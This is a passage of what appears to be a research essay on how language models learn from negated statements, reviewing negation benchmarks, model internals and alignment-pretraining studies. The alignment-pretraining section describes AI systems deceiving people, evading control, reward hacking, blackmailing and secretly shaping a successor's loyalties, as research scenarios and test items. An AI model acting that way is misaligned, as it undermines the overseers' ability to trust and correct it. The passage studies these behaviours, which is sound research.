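We can try this in the version of the toy model where the two frames share a parameter. In the first step, the denial raises the shared parameter by 0.5 and the penalty lowers it by 0.5, so the probability of "smoke" in the affirmative frame stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.622. After the second step, that probability has fallen to 0.469, while the probability of "smoke" in the negated frame has risen to 0.680. The probability of the whole sentence "Marlow does smoke" ends up at 0.293, compared with 0.427 without the penalty and 0.450 at the start. So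 the penalty can produce the right result even in a model whose structure favours spillover. But somebody has to identify the affirmative counterpart of every denial and be sure that it is false.

### Reducing spillover without a penalty

Sun and colleagues tested two other remedies that do not change the loss. In the first, they rewrote texts so that related words made the surprising keyword easier to predict. For example, their version of the banana text describes a fully ripe banana as "a bright red-orange color" before calling it vermilion. In the second, they cancelled the largest 8% of weight changes during training and kept the rest. The table gives the typical reduction in the priming score.

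| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the keyword | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancelling the largest weight changes | 96% | 70% | 50% |

With both remedies, the models still learned the original text. The first remedy was tested only on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, and their priming would probably have been lower on a second measurement anyway. But simple rewrites that didn't prepare for the keyword reduced priming less, so this can't explain the whole reduction. The second remedy was discovered by chance, and it is not clear why it works.

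*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* also fine-tuned a model on the Narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and trained it again on the same text. For LLaMA 3 8B, accuracy on the two-step question rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% accuracy after training on the Referencing text.

These remedies would probably make a denial spread less, but they wouldn't necessarily teach the model that the claim is false. Cancelling weight changes, for instance, doesn't distinguish between "Marlow smokes" and "Marlow does not smoke". I think the more promising approach is to train the model on text where it must use the fact properly to predict some other part, as in the Referencing text and the tag experiment. A set of denials could do this if it included texts whose continuation depends on them, such as a scene in which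 someone offers Marlow a cigarette and he turns it down, or a direct question with the answer "no". Repeating "Marlow does not smoke" in ten different wordings would not do this, since the model could predict all ten just by associating Marlow with smoking.

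## Pretraining on text about AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models on millions of documents in which an AI system has a chance to deceive people or gain power and decides against it. These documents closely resemble a scene in which someone offers Marlow a cigarette and he turns it down. The models became much less inclined to misbehave, which is the opposite of what we would expect if naming a misdeed mattered more than denying it. But the documents also describe what the AI does instead, so the result is weaker evidence about the word "not" than it might seem.

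### The models and the test

Tice and colleagues tested Turner's worry that writing about badly behaved AI makes AI behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of "midtraining", a stage with higher-quality data at the end of pretraining. They trained one model on unfiltered text, including whatever it contained about AI, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. In the "misalignment documents", an AI acts against the people it should serve, for example by deceiving them or evading their control. In the "alignment documents", the AI faces the same kind of choice and acts well.

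The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI and asks it to answer A or B. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders. They drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the synthetic documents around the same situations. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the documents don't cover.

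The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for the article questions after post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. For that column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
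|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered + misalignment documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered + misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 |
| Unfiltered + misalignment documents at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Unfiltered + alignment documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Unfiltered + alignment documents at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
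| Filtered + alignment documents throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 |

Including misalignment documents throughout training raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 51%, a small increase that leaves it at chance (50%). Models trained on such documents late in training are stronger evidence of harm. They chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time, with about a tenth as many documents.

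After post-training, though, the model that read misalignment documents throughout did better than the unfiltered one (21% against 34%), while the models that read them late did worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they don't test this. The benefit of the alignment documents was more consistent and survived post-training in every version.

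It also persisted after further fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions. An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum had reported the opposite, that models moved back towards the rates they had before post-training. Because the reported result reversed and each model was trained only once, I wouldn't put much weight on either result about fine-tuning.

### How the alignment documents were written

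The alignment documents mention the misdeed, so this bears on the association argument. To produce them, Tice and colleagues gave a language model the situation, the action taken and the action not taken, and told it to explain the AI's choice and "why it would not do the other alternative action". The model had to paraphrase both actions instead of copying them.

Some documents say explicitly that the AI does not commit the misdeed, while others show it through the plot. In one sample, written as a textbook chapter, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after people revoke its permissions. It reports the gap and does not build a backdoor, and a section of the chapter gives the reasons against building one. In a science-fiction passage, an AI that seems to have escaped human control runs simulations of conquest, then stops them and reflects on its goals.

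For text like this, the fall in misaligned choices counts against the dominance reading, on which "X does Y" should gain more probability than "X does not do Y". It also counts against the belief reading, as far as this test can measure it, because the two options in a question can't both become more likely. The topic reading is still possible, because nobody checked whether these models bring up deception more often when they write freely about AI.

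The most useful comparison is between the filtered model, which was trained on very little text about AI misconduct, and a version also trained on millions of alignment documents that raise the possibility of misconduct and reject it. Adding these documents reduced misaligned choices from 31% to 4% on the article questions and from 22% to 4% on the textbook questions. If the association argument were right about such text, misaligned choices would have increased.

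However, besides denying the misdeed, the documents state, usually at length, that the AI did something else, such as reporting the security gap. The model could have learned its good behaviour entirely from these assertions, while the denials taught it nothing or did some harm that the assertions outweighed.

A system that only counted words might still get the right answers. The misalignment documents mirror the alignment documents by explaining why the AI did not take the honest course, so both sets mention honest and dishonest actions close to the word "AI". But a document probably mentions the chosen action more often than the rejected one, and that difference could be enough for the system to prefer the chosen action. Tice and colleagues don't report how often each action appears, so we can't rule this out.

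One set of training texts that concentrated on good conduct consisted of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Models trained on these stories did much worse on the test than models trained on the alignment documents. This might mean that naming the misdeed and rejecting it helps, but the stories also have lower stakes and are mostly plot and scenery.

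We can't learn much about negation from the filtered model either. The filter removed any document that contained both a term such as "robot" and a word such as "manipulates", even if a "not" came between them. It would have removed "this robot never manipulates anyone" along with stories about killer robots. It also removed a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions, but we don't know how much of that came from removing assertions.

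An earlier experiment at Anthropic came closer to testing plain denials. Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025) trained Claude models on invented documents about whether Claude "reward hacks", or cheats on a task to get a high score. According to AI Futures Project, one set of documents described Claude as doing this constantly, and the other described it as well aligned and never doing it. Hu and colleagues found that documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could increase or decrease how often a model did it. If the documents with "never" caused the decrease, the model learned roughly what a denial states. But praise for Claude's general alignment could have had the same effect, and Hu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

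### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect or added to it.

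On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on the alignment documents did best and the one trained on the misalignment documents did worst, as expected. The three models differed less than those of Tice and colleagues, and all three scored much better.

The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven sets of chat tests, including ones for deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and blackmail in a scenario that tempts the model to commit it. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of the seven. The model trained on alignment documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by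 cheating, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

This looks like a problem for Tice and colleagues' hope that their documents instil good behaviour generally, but the two studies differ in several ways:

- Tice and colleagues' post-training included safety examples and no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's was the reverse.
- OpenAI's models reasoned before answering, while Tice and colleagues read off a single letter.
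- OpenAI trained on the documents alone, in one block after pretraining, while Tice and colleagues always mixed them with other text.

The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI used far fewer tokens than the 5.5 billion in the largest runs by Tice and colleagues, but Tice and colleagues' late-stage models showed large effects with only about 500 million. I suspect the choice of tests matters most, because the effect disappeared only on the chat and agent tests, and Tice and colleagues had nothing comparable.

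Both document-trained models did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test, and clearly better on two. So it mostly didn't matter whether the AI in the documents committed the misdeed or declined it, as we would expect if the models had learned the topic but not whether the AI misbehaved. But the association argument also predicts that the shared topic makes misconduct more likely, and here it accompanied better behaviour. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient to the models, whatever the AI in them did. The models may also have become better at recognising tests. The baseline had no extra training on unrelated text in place of the documents, so the improvement might not be due to their subject.

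### Does later training outweigh it?

AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* inspired the question about the successor, argued before these experiments that there was little to fear from such text, mainly because post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, and when it misbehaves, for instance by flattering users, the cause is more often what post-training rewarded. The group expects reasoning training to take a growing share of computing power and to produce its own problems, such as a drive to succeed at tasks regardless of instructions. It also discusses the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the reward hacking.

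The evidence is divided. After identical post-training, Tice and colleagues' models still ranged from 7% to 43% on the article questions, so pretraining text had more than a minor influence there. But their safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, and training against deception might have closed the gap. OpenAI's results support AI Futures Project's view, at least for behaviour in realistic settings. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a later paper, describes the evidence as mixed, with effects that persisted through reinforcement learning in one study, faded during reasoning training in another, and weakened in a third when the model had to resist pressure.

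AI Futures Project also objected that Hu and colleagues had used fine-tuning, which makes documents far more salient than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this, since their documents had the largest effects when they came last, at least when measured before post-training. But ordinary web text about AI also had an effect, if we can trust the comparison with the filtered model.

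The group's claim that its own writing is too small a share of the training data to matter is untested, because nobody has measured the effect of adding or removing a single essay. Its suggestion that a million stories about good AI might produce good AI has been tested better. Tice and colleagues wrote over seven million alignment documents, which worked well on the researchers' own test, but the fiction with good AI characters did not.

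None of these arguments is about negation. If post-training erases most of what a model learned from text about AI, it presumably erases the effects of both "AI systems deceive" and "AI systems do not deceive". A denial would then do little harm, even if the association argument were right about pretraining.

### The comparison nobody has run

A direct test would compare three sets of training text that are identical except for one kind of sentence. In the first set, AI systems do Y, for example "AI systems hide their abilities in tests". In the second, they do not do Y. The third never mentions Y and instead has a sentence of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as how AI systems sort files. A program would have to add or remove the "not", because a language model asked to write a denial tends to add reasons and a description of what the AI does instead. A fourth set could contain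 only the good conduct ("AI systems show their full abilities in tests"), to measure how much of the benefit of the usual alignment documents comes from describing good conduct.

The studies so far only approximate this comparison. Tice and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, which is close to the set that never mentions Y. Adding alignment documents to that text gives something like the set of denials, except that the documents also describe good conduct. Their tables give no rate for filtered text plus misalignment documents, so one of the three parts is missing. OpenAI's study has a similar gap, because its third model had already been trained on ordinary text about AI.

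After training, one would ask each model whether AI systems do Y and compare how much "yes" and "no" each gained, as with the question about Marlow. One would also count how often each model mentions Y when writing freely about AI, and test whether it does Y when given the opportunity. If the model trained on the denials learned what they state, it should do Y less often than the model that never read about Y.

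This needn't be expensive. Tice and colleagues got some of their largest effects from a final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and they generated about a billion tokens for roughly $500. Testing the models both before and after post-training would be worthwhile, because their results changed so much between the two.

The hardest part would be interpreting a bad result. A model that reads thousands of times that AI systems do not hide their abilities might infer that people have some reason to suspect they do. If asked whether AI systems hide their abilities, it would then be more likely to answer "yes" because it had understood the denials, rather than because it had missed the "not". Researchers could test this explanation by putting the same denials where they are routine, such as in a product specification, and seeing whether the effect goes away.

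## How well trained models handle negation

A model has to account for the "not" in "AI systems do not hide their abilities in tests" to learn what the sentence states. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether trained models do this by giving them negated sentences and questions. Early models often gave the same answer with and without the "not". Some current models still do so about half the time on one kind of question, although models handle other kinds well.

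### Filling in the blank

The best-known example comes from *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and assigned "fly" a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. It also completed both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog".

The paper added a negation to tens of thousands of such sentences. It then measured the correlation between the model's rankings of possible words for the original and negated versions, where 1 means the same order, and how often the top word stayed the same. The table gives the results for BERT-large.

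| Type of fact | Rank correlation | Same top word |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 0.88 | 20% |
| Date of birth | 0.57 | 0.3% |
| Place of death | 0.87 | 13% |
| One subject per answer (e.g. capitals) | 0.47 | 23% |
| Many subjects per answer | 0.85 | 45% |
| Many subjects, many answers | 0.89 | 54% |
| Common sense (e.g. birds) | 0.89 | 31% |
| Reading-test questions | 0.87 | 42% |

BERT-large changed its top word in 69% of the common-sense pairs, so the birds example isn't typical of it. One version of ELMo, an older model, kept its top word in up to 89% of pairs. But a new word isn't necessarily sensible, and the high correlations suggest that the "not" often had little effect.

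A correlation over a whole vocabulary can be high simply because most words are implausible in both sentences. The paper therefore also compared sentences about different people, such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". For most types of fact, changing the person altered BERT-large's ranking more than adding a "not" did. This fits the association argument's premise that content words outweigh the negation marker. However, some of the difference is correct, because a new subject usually has a different right answer, while "Einstein was not born in" should still be completed with a place.

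Fill-in-the-blank tests also don't let a model decline to answer, and a negated sentence has a huge number of true completions. After "The capital of X is not", BERT's top choices were words like "listed" and "known" instead of cities. The paper counts this as a success, since people write sentences with these endings more often than "The capital of X is not Paris".

### Larger models that did worse

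*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-Neo models, which predict the next token, at sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were given openings such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of". The score was the share of a model's top predictions, weighted by probability, that appeared on a list of wrong completions, which for this opening included "drug" and "medicine". It stayed below 0.15 at every size but rose as the models grew.

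The score rose sharply when the true statement came first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". It rose further when a placeholder replaced "expectorant" in both sentences. With the subject hidden, the model couldn't be recalling a word it associated with expectorants, so it was probably copying "medicine" from the prompt. Some errors that look like evidence for learned associations may therefore be copying.

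Truong and colleagues also asked models whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on negation. Most did no better than chance, and the exceptions had all been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

A decline with size was surprising enough that a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry was NeQA, a set of negated questions with two possible answers each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For example, "Child does not want?" has the options "love" and "marriage", and "marriage" counts as correct. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks, including a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the original contest. The table gives PaLM's accuracy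 on the negated questions, in percent.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One worked example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| The same example with its reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Accuracy on the plain question fell as the models grew to 62 billion parameters and then partly recovered in larger models, so Wei and colleagues call the pattern U-shaped. In an explanation they call speculative, they suggest that each task contains a distractor, which here is the question without its "not". Small models can't answer the question with or without the "not", so they guess. Medium-sized models answer the question as if the "not" weren't there, so they choose the wrong option. Large enough models can ignore the distractor.

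Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, the paper that introduced NeQA, tested a similar explanation by measuring the two abilities separately. Let t₁ be a model's accuracy on the original questions and t₂ its accuracy at telling original questions from negated ones. They convert t₂ into a score s₂ that runs from 0 at chance to 1 at perfect, and combine the two:

s₂ = (t₂ − 0.5) / 0.5

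accuracy on negated questions = t₁ · s₂ + (1 − t₁)(1 − s₂)

A model that always ignores the "not" has s₂ = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − t₁, which falls as its knowledge improves. In OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series, the first version of the largest model, davinci, had a t₁ of 88% but a t₂ of only 51%. Two later versions had t₂ values of 95% and 99%.

| Model | Original questions (t₁) | Telling them apart (t₂) | Predicted by the formula | Measured on negated questions |
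|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

The formula gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size. Zhang and colleagues say they meant it to explain the shape of the curve, not to predict accuracy. The last two rows show that a model can tell negated questions from ordinary ones almost perfectly and still often choose the wrong answer.

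The prompt made a large difference here too. When davinci was given several examples without reasoning, its accuracy on the negated questions dropped from 31% to 9%. The examples seem to have taught it the format, so that it picked the answer to the original question even more often. When the examples included reasoning, its accuracy was 89%.

Many of the dataset's questions are awkward ("Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?"), but people could work out what they meant. When the contest's organisers had people check 50 of the questions, the answers matched the labels every time. Zhang and colleagues also took their test questions from a subset on which larger models did clearly better without the negation, which makes a decline easier to see. The exact accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how often models misread negation in ordinary text.

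### Answering correctly and writing the opposite

In the tests so far, a model may have answered a question wrong because it didn't know the fact. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) checked for this by testing each fact twice. It used 4,000 common-sense claims from a database, half of them false. In one test, the model answered a question such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, it was given the keywords "lion, located at, ocean" and had to write a short factual sentence. For a false claim, the sentence needed a negation, as in "Lions don't live in the ocean".

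The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt contained ten worked examples, half of them with false claims.

| Model | False claims: answers "no" | False claims: writes a negated sentence | True claims: writes an affirmative sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11B | 80.8 | 28.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-3 | 66.9 | 79.8 | 30.9 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-002) | 84.7 | 61.4 | 88.9 |
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 78.4 | 90.4 |

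Flan-T5 correctly answered "no" to about four in five questions about false claims, but wrote sentences affirming most of the same claims. Chen and colleagues call this a "belief conflict". GPT-3 did the reverse and negated most of the true claims, so models of this period didn't all lean towards the affirmative. The gap between answers and written sentences was much smaller for ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues suspect training on human feedback helped, because such feedback often contains corrections and instructions not to do something.

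They attribute the conflict to two features of training text. The first is co-occurrence. They grouped the claims by how often the subject and object appear together in a collection of common-sense statements and one of Wikipedia sentences. Three of the best models did noticeably worse on the false claims whose words appeared together most often, and best on the true claims whose words did. For example, the models tended to write that worms can eat birds.

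This supports the topic reading, but it doesn't show that a denial has the same effect as an assertion. Worms and birds appear together because people write that birds eat worms, so the error comes from reversing the roles in a true assertion. The most frequent group also had only 126 false claims, and the two collections are proxies for the models' real training data.

The second feature is that people seldom write down negative facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. When Chen and colleagues kept five examples with true claims in the prompt and raised the number with false claims from five to fifteen, InstructGPT wrote more of the needed negations without doing worse on the true claims. This shows that a prompt can shift the tendency, but testing whether the training text caused it would require comparing models trained on different text.

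Negation is common in general text. Chen and colleagues cite a count in which 23% to 30% of sentences contain one. A model therefore has plenty of text from which to learn what "not" does, but very little that directly states where lions don't live.

The form of the input also mattered. When the model got the question instead of the keywords and had to reply with a sentence, its accuracy was close to that on the yes-or-no test. Without any examples, about 85% of InstructGPT's replies to the question began with "yes" or "no", so it had in effect answered first and then written a sentence to match. With only keywords, it had to determine whether to negate the sentence while writing it, and joining the three keywords in the affirmative was easier.

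### What is not the capital of Spain?

Current models still make mistakes of this general kind. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues built about 105,000 pairs of questions that differ only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" Other versions use "isn't", "never" or "by no means". The questions come from six existing datasets, which cover general facts, logic puzzles about invented people, and pictures.

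The researchers first asked each model the ordinary question. If it answered correctly, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated version. The table gives averages in percent. The averages for Llama and OLMo leave out the picture questions, which these models can't process.

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Correct answers that changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
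| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to both versions in 52% of the cases it had originally got right, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always the right type, such as another city in place of Madrid.

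The Gemma models improved with size, unlike the GPT-Neo and mid-sized PaLM models. The scoring probably accounts for some of the difference. Yoon and colleagues count only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a larger model can't lose points just by knowing more facts. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the test holds t₁ at 100% and measures only how the model handles the "not".

The models repeated an answer more often when they were surer of it, although one might expect a model that is certain Madrid is the capital to rule Madrid out more easily. The additive toy model would also repeat surer answers more often, because its "not" shifts a word's score by the same amount whatever the subject. As an example with invented numbers, suppose "not" lowers the score of the original answer by 5 relative to its nearest rival. An answer that led by 3 would then fall behind, but one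 that led by 8 would still lead by 3.

Models also had favourite answers under negation. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital of some country, it will be right about Spain but wrong about France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases where the original answer wasn't its favourite, but in only 34% where it was. Part of this difference may be circular, because repeating an answer often could itself make it the favourite.

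Questions like these may not be a fair test. People hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, and almost any word would be a correct answer. A helpful reader might assume that the "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". This would also explain the effect of confidence, since correcting a question seems more reasonable when the intended question is more obvious. However, people are unlikely to type "by no means" by accident, and a model that understood the question but suspected a mistake could say so.

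GPT-5.6 Luna, at least, seems able to understand the negated questions. Yoon and colleagues also used it to screen them for grammar, ambiguity, and whether the negation applied to the whole question. It rejected about 17%, mostly because "never" had added a reference to time. But when it later answered the remaining questions, it repeated the original answer about half the time. In the screening task, though, it saw both versions of each question and the correct answer side by side, which made the negation hard to miss.

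The errors are also fairly easy to reduce. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by exaggerating the model's own reaction to the "not". The target scores for the first token of the answer were

target = scores without "not" + β × (scores with "not" − scores without "not")

They chose β for each question so that some other answer beat the original, by a larger margin if the model had been more confident. After training only on general-fact questions, the model changed 97% of its answers on such questions, up from 58%, and 85% on the other five datasets, up from 47%. Its average score on four general benchmarks hardly changed (78.0 to 77.7).

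Unlikelihood training, the method Hosseini and colleagues used on BERT, raised the rate on general facts to almost 100%, but only 54% of the new answers were of the right type. The model had learned to avoid "Madrid" without learning that it should name another city. Ordinary fine-tuning on chosen alternatives instead made the model rely on a few stock answers. Penalties meant to teach negation can stop a model from making the original mistake without improving how it interprets the sentence.

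### Judging whether a statement is true

The results look much better when the model only has to judge a complete statement. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested six open base models (pretrained only) and their post-trained versions on whether statements with and without negation are true. It compared the models' answers with those of probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations.

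Probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Several of the base models still answered badly when asked, but answered well after post-training. So some of the base models' failures came from not using information they already contained about the statement.

The probe result is stronger evidence that the model registers negation if one probe has to classify both affirmative and negated statements. A negated statement is true exactly when its affirmative counterpart is false, so a probe trained only on negated statements could succeed by detecting how well "Madrid" goes with "capital of Spain" and reversing the label, even if the model had ignored the "not". The post-trained models' own answers don't have this problem, because a model that ignored the "not" would call "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" true.

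Post-training doesn't always help a model use the information it represents. Laubrock also asked the models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and post-training made those answers worse on average. The improvement on negated statements probably comes from practice at answering questions about a text. The instruction-tuned models that Truong and colleagues tested showed a similar advantage.

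These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues if one looks at what each task asks the model to produce.

| Task | Output | Can the model go wrong by producing the word it associates with the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| "Birds cannot ___" | A word | Yes ("fly") |
| "What is not the capital of Spain?" | A name | Yes ("Madrid") |
| "Child does not want?", with two options | A letter | Yes, by choosing the option "love" |
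| "lion, located at, ocean" | A sentence | Yes, by joining the keywords |
| "Do lions live in the ocean?" | Yes or no | No |
| "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." True? | Yes or no | No |

In the first four tasks, the model can answer with the strongly associated word or phrase, so the "not", or the knowledge that the claim is false, has to outweigh that association. In the last two, the model gives a verdict, and "Madrid" isn't one of the choices. It still has to combine the fact with the negation, but it doesn't have to suppress a familiar answer and find another. People who understand "not" can also find it harder to name something that isn't the capital of Spain than to judge a statement about Madrid.

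But a yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee good results. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether conclusions follow from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Each model's score was the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" was right and the other on questions where "no" was right. Only nine models beat chance. Most of the others leaned towards one answer whatever the question, even without any negation.

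The wording of the negation also mattered. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, such as whether a conclusion is "incorrect" and whether it is "not correct", so a test that uses only one wording could make a model look much better or worse than another wording would. Some of the "wrong" answers may also come from a reasonable reading of the question, because "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree in ordinary English.

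The evidence in *Represented but misread* that models can register negation is stronger than the evidence from the repeated "Madrid" that they can't. A model can fail for many reasons, including an odd question or a fixed preference for one answer, but it is unlikely to succeed on balanced true and false statements by accident. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same general point about testing models, although it also lists negation as an area where they seemed systematically weak. The results of Yoon and colleagues suggest that some of this weakness remains, at least when a model has to reject a familiar answer.

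### From reading a denial to learning from one

All the tests above put the "not" in the prompt and ask about facts the model learned earlier, most presumably from affirmative text. If a model replies "Madrid" to the question about Spain, it is still using a link it learned from assertions, despite the "not" in the question. This doesn't tell us what link the model would form if it had read only denials, as with Marlow. The artificial-language experiment with BERT came closer to that case because some of its subjects appeared in training only with "not".

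Zhang and colleagues ran one small experiment that does vary the training text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences labelled as positive or negative. After most sentences, the text continued "This does suggest it is" and then "good" or "bad". After a small share, it continued "This does not suggest it is" instead. They then tested whether the models could complete both versions.

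When only 0.01% of the examples were negated, larger models did worse on the negated version. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% larger models did better. Making three passes through the data instead of one had a similar effect to adding more negated examples. So the models at first continued "does not suggest" the way they had learned to continue "does suggest", and they needed enough negated examples to learn the difference.

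This fits the evidence that networks learn simple associations before combinations, and it supports the association argument for a model that has seen very few negations. But it also shows that a small share of negations may be enough. One example in a hundred was enough here, far less than the share of negated sentences in general text, though every example used the same wording, which made the pattern easy to learn. The spillover also ran from assertions to denials, whereas the association argument is about spillover from denials to assertions.

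The reading tests are relevant to learning mainly because they show whether a model registers the "not" at all. Laubrock's results suggest that the open models he tested do, at least in simple statements. The results don't show how much the contexts with and without "not" share (K), since the additive toy model also registers the "not" and still has large spillover. If current models treat "not" partly as a shift of fixed size, as the effect of confidence weakly suggests, then training on "Marlow does not smoke" could still raise the score of "smoke" in the affirmative frame.

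The tests are more directly useful for choosing how to examine a model trained on denials. "What does Marlow not do?" would be a poor question, because a model could have learned the denial and still misinterpret the "not" in the question. It is better to ask both "Does Marlow smoke?" and "Does Marlow avoid smoking?", because a model that simply favors "yes" or "no" would get one of them wrong. Even a clear "no" to the first wouldn't be enough, given what Chen and colleagues found, because the same model might still write a story in which Marlow lights a cigarette.

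## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"

A model can register the "not" in a statement about Madrid and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Perhaps some parts of the model process the "not" while others make the associated word more likely regardless, and the task determines which have more effect. Two studies from 2026 examined the internals of open models and found something like this, though they give different explanations for why the negation is so often outweighed.

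### Layers, heads and switching parts off

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). It keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to that vector in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. It uses many attention heads, each with its own weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier position. The second step, an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score the possible next tokens.

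Because every step adds to the vector, a word's final score is approximately the sum of contributions from the heads and MLPs. Researchers can see which words one component promotes or suppresses by converting its output directly into word scores, a method called the logit lens.

This doesn't prove that the component affects the answer. To test that, researchers can switch a head off, or "patch" it by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. For example, they can run a question containing "not" but patch one head with its output from the same question without "not". If the model then gives the answer it gave without "not", that head helps to carry out the negation.

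### Heads that promote the associated word

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 162 pairs of prompts in four wordings each. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and with "not" in place of "indeed" it should continue with "dog". The test checks only which of the two words has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. The table gives the results in percent.

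| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | "Not" shifts the preference the right way | Correct with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

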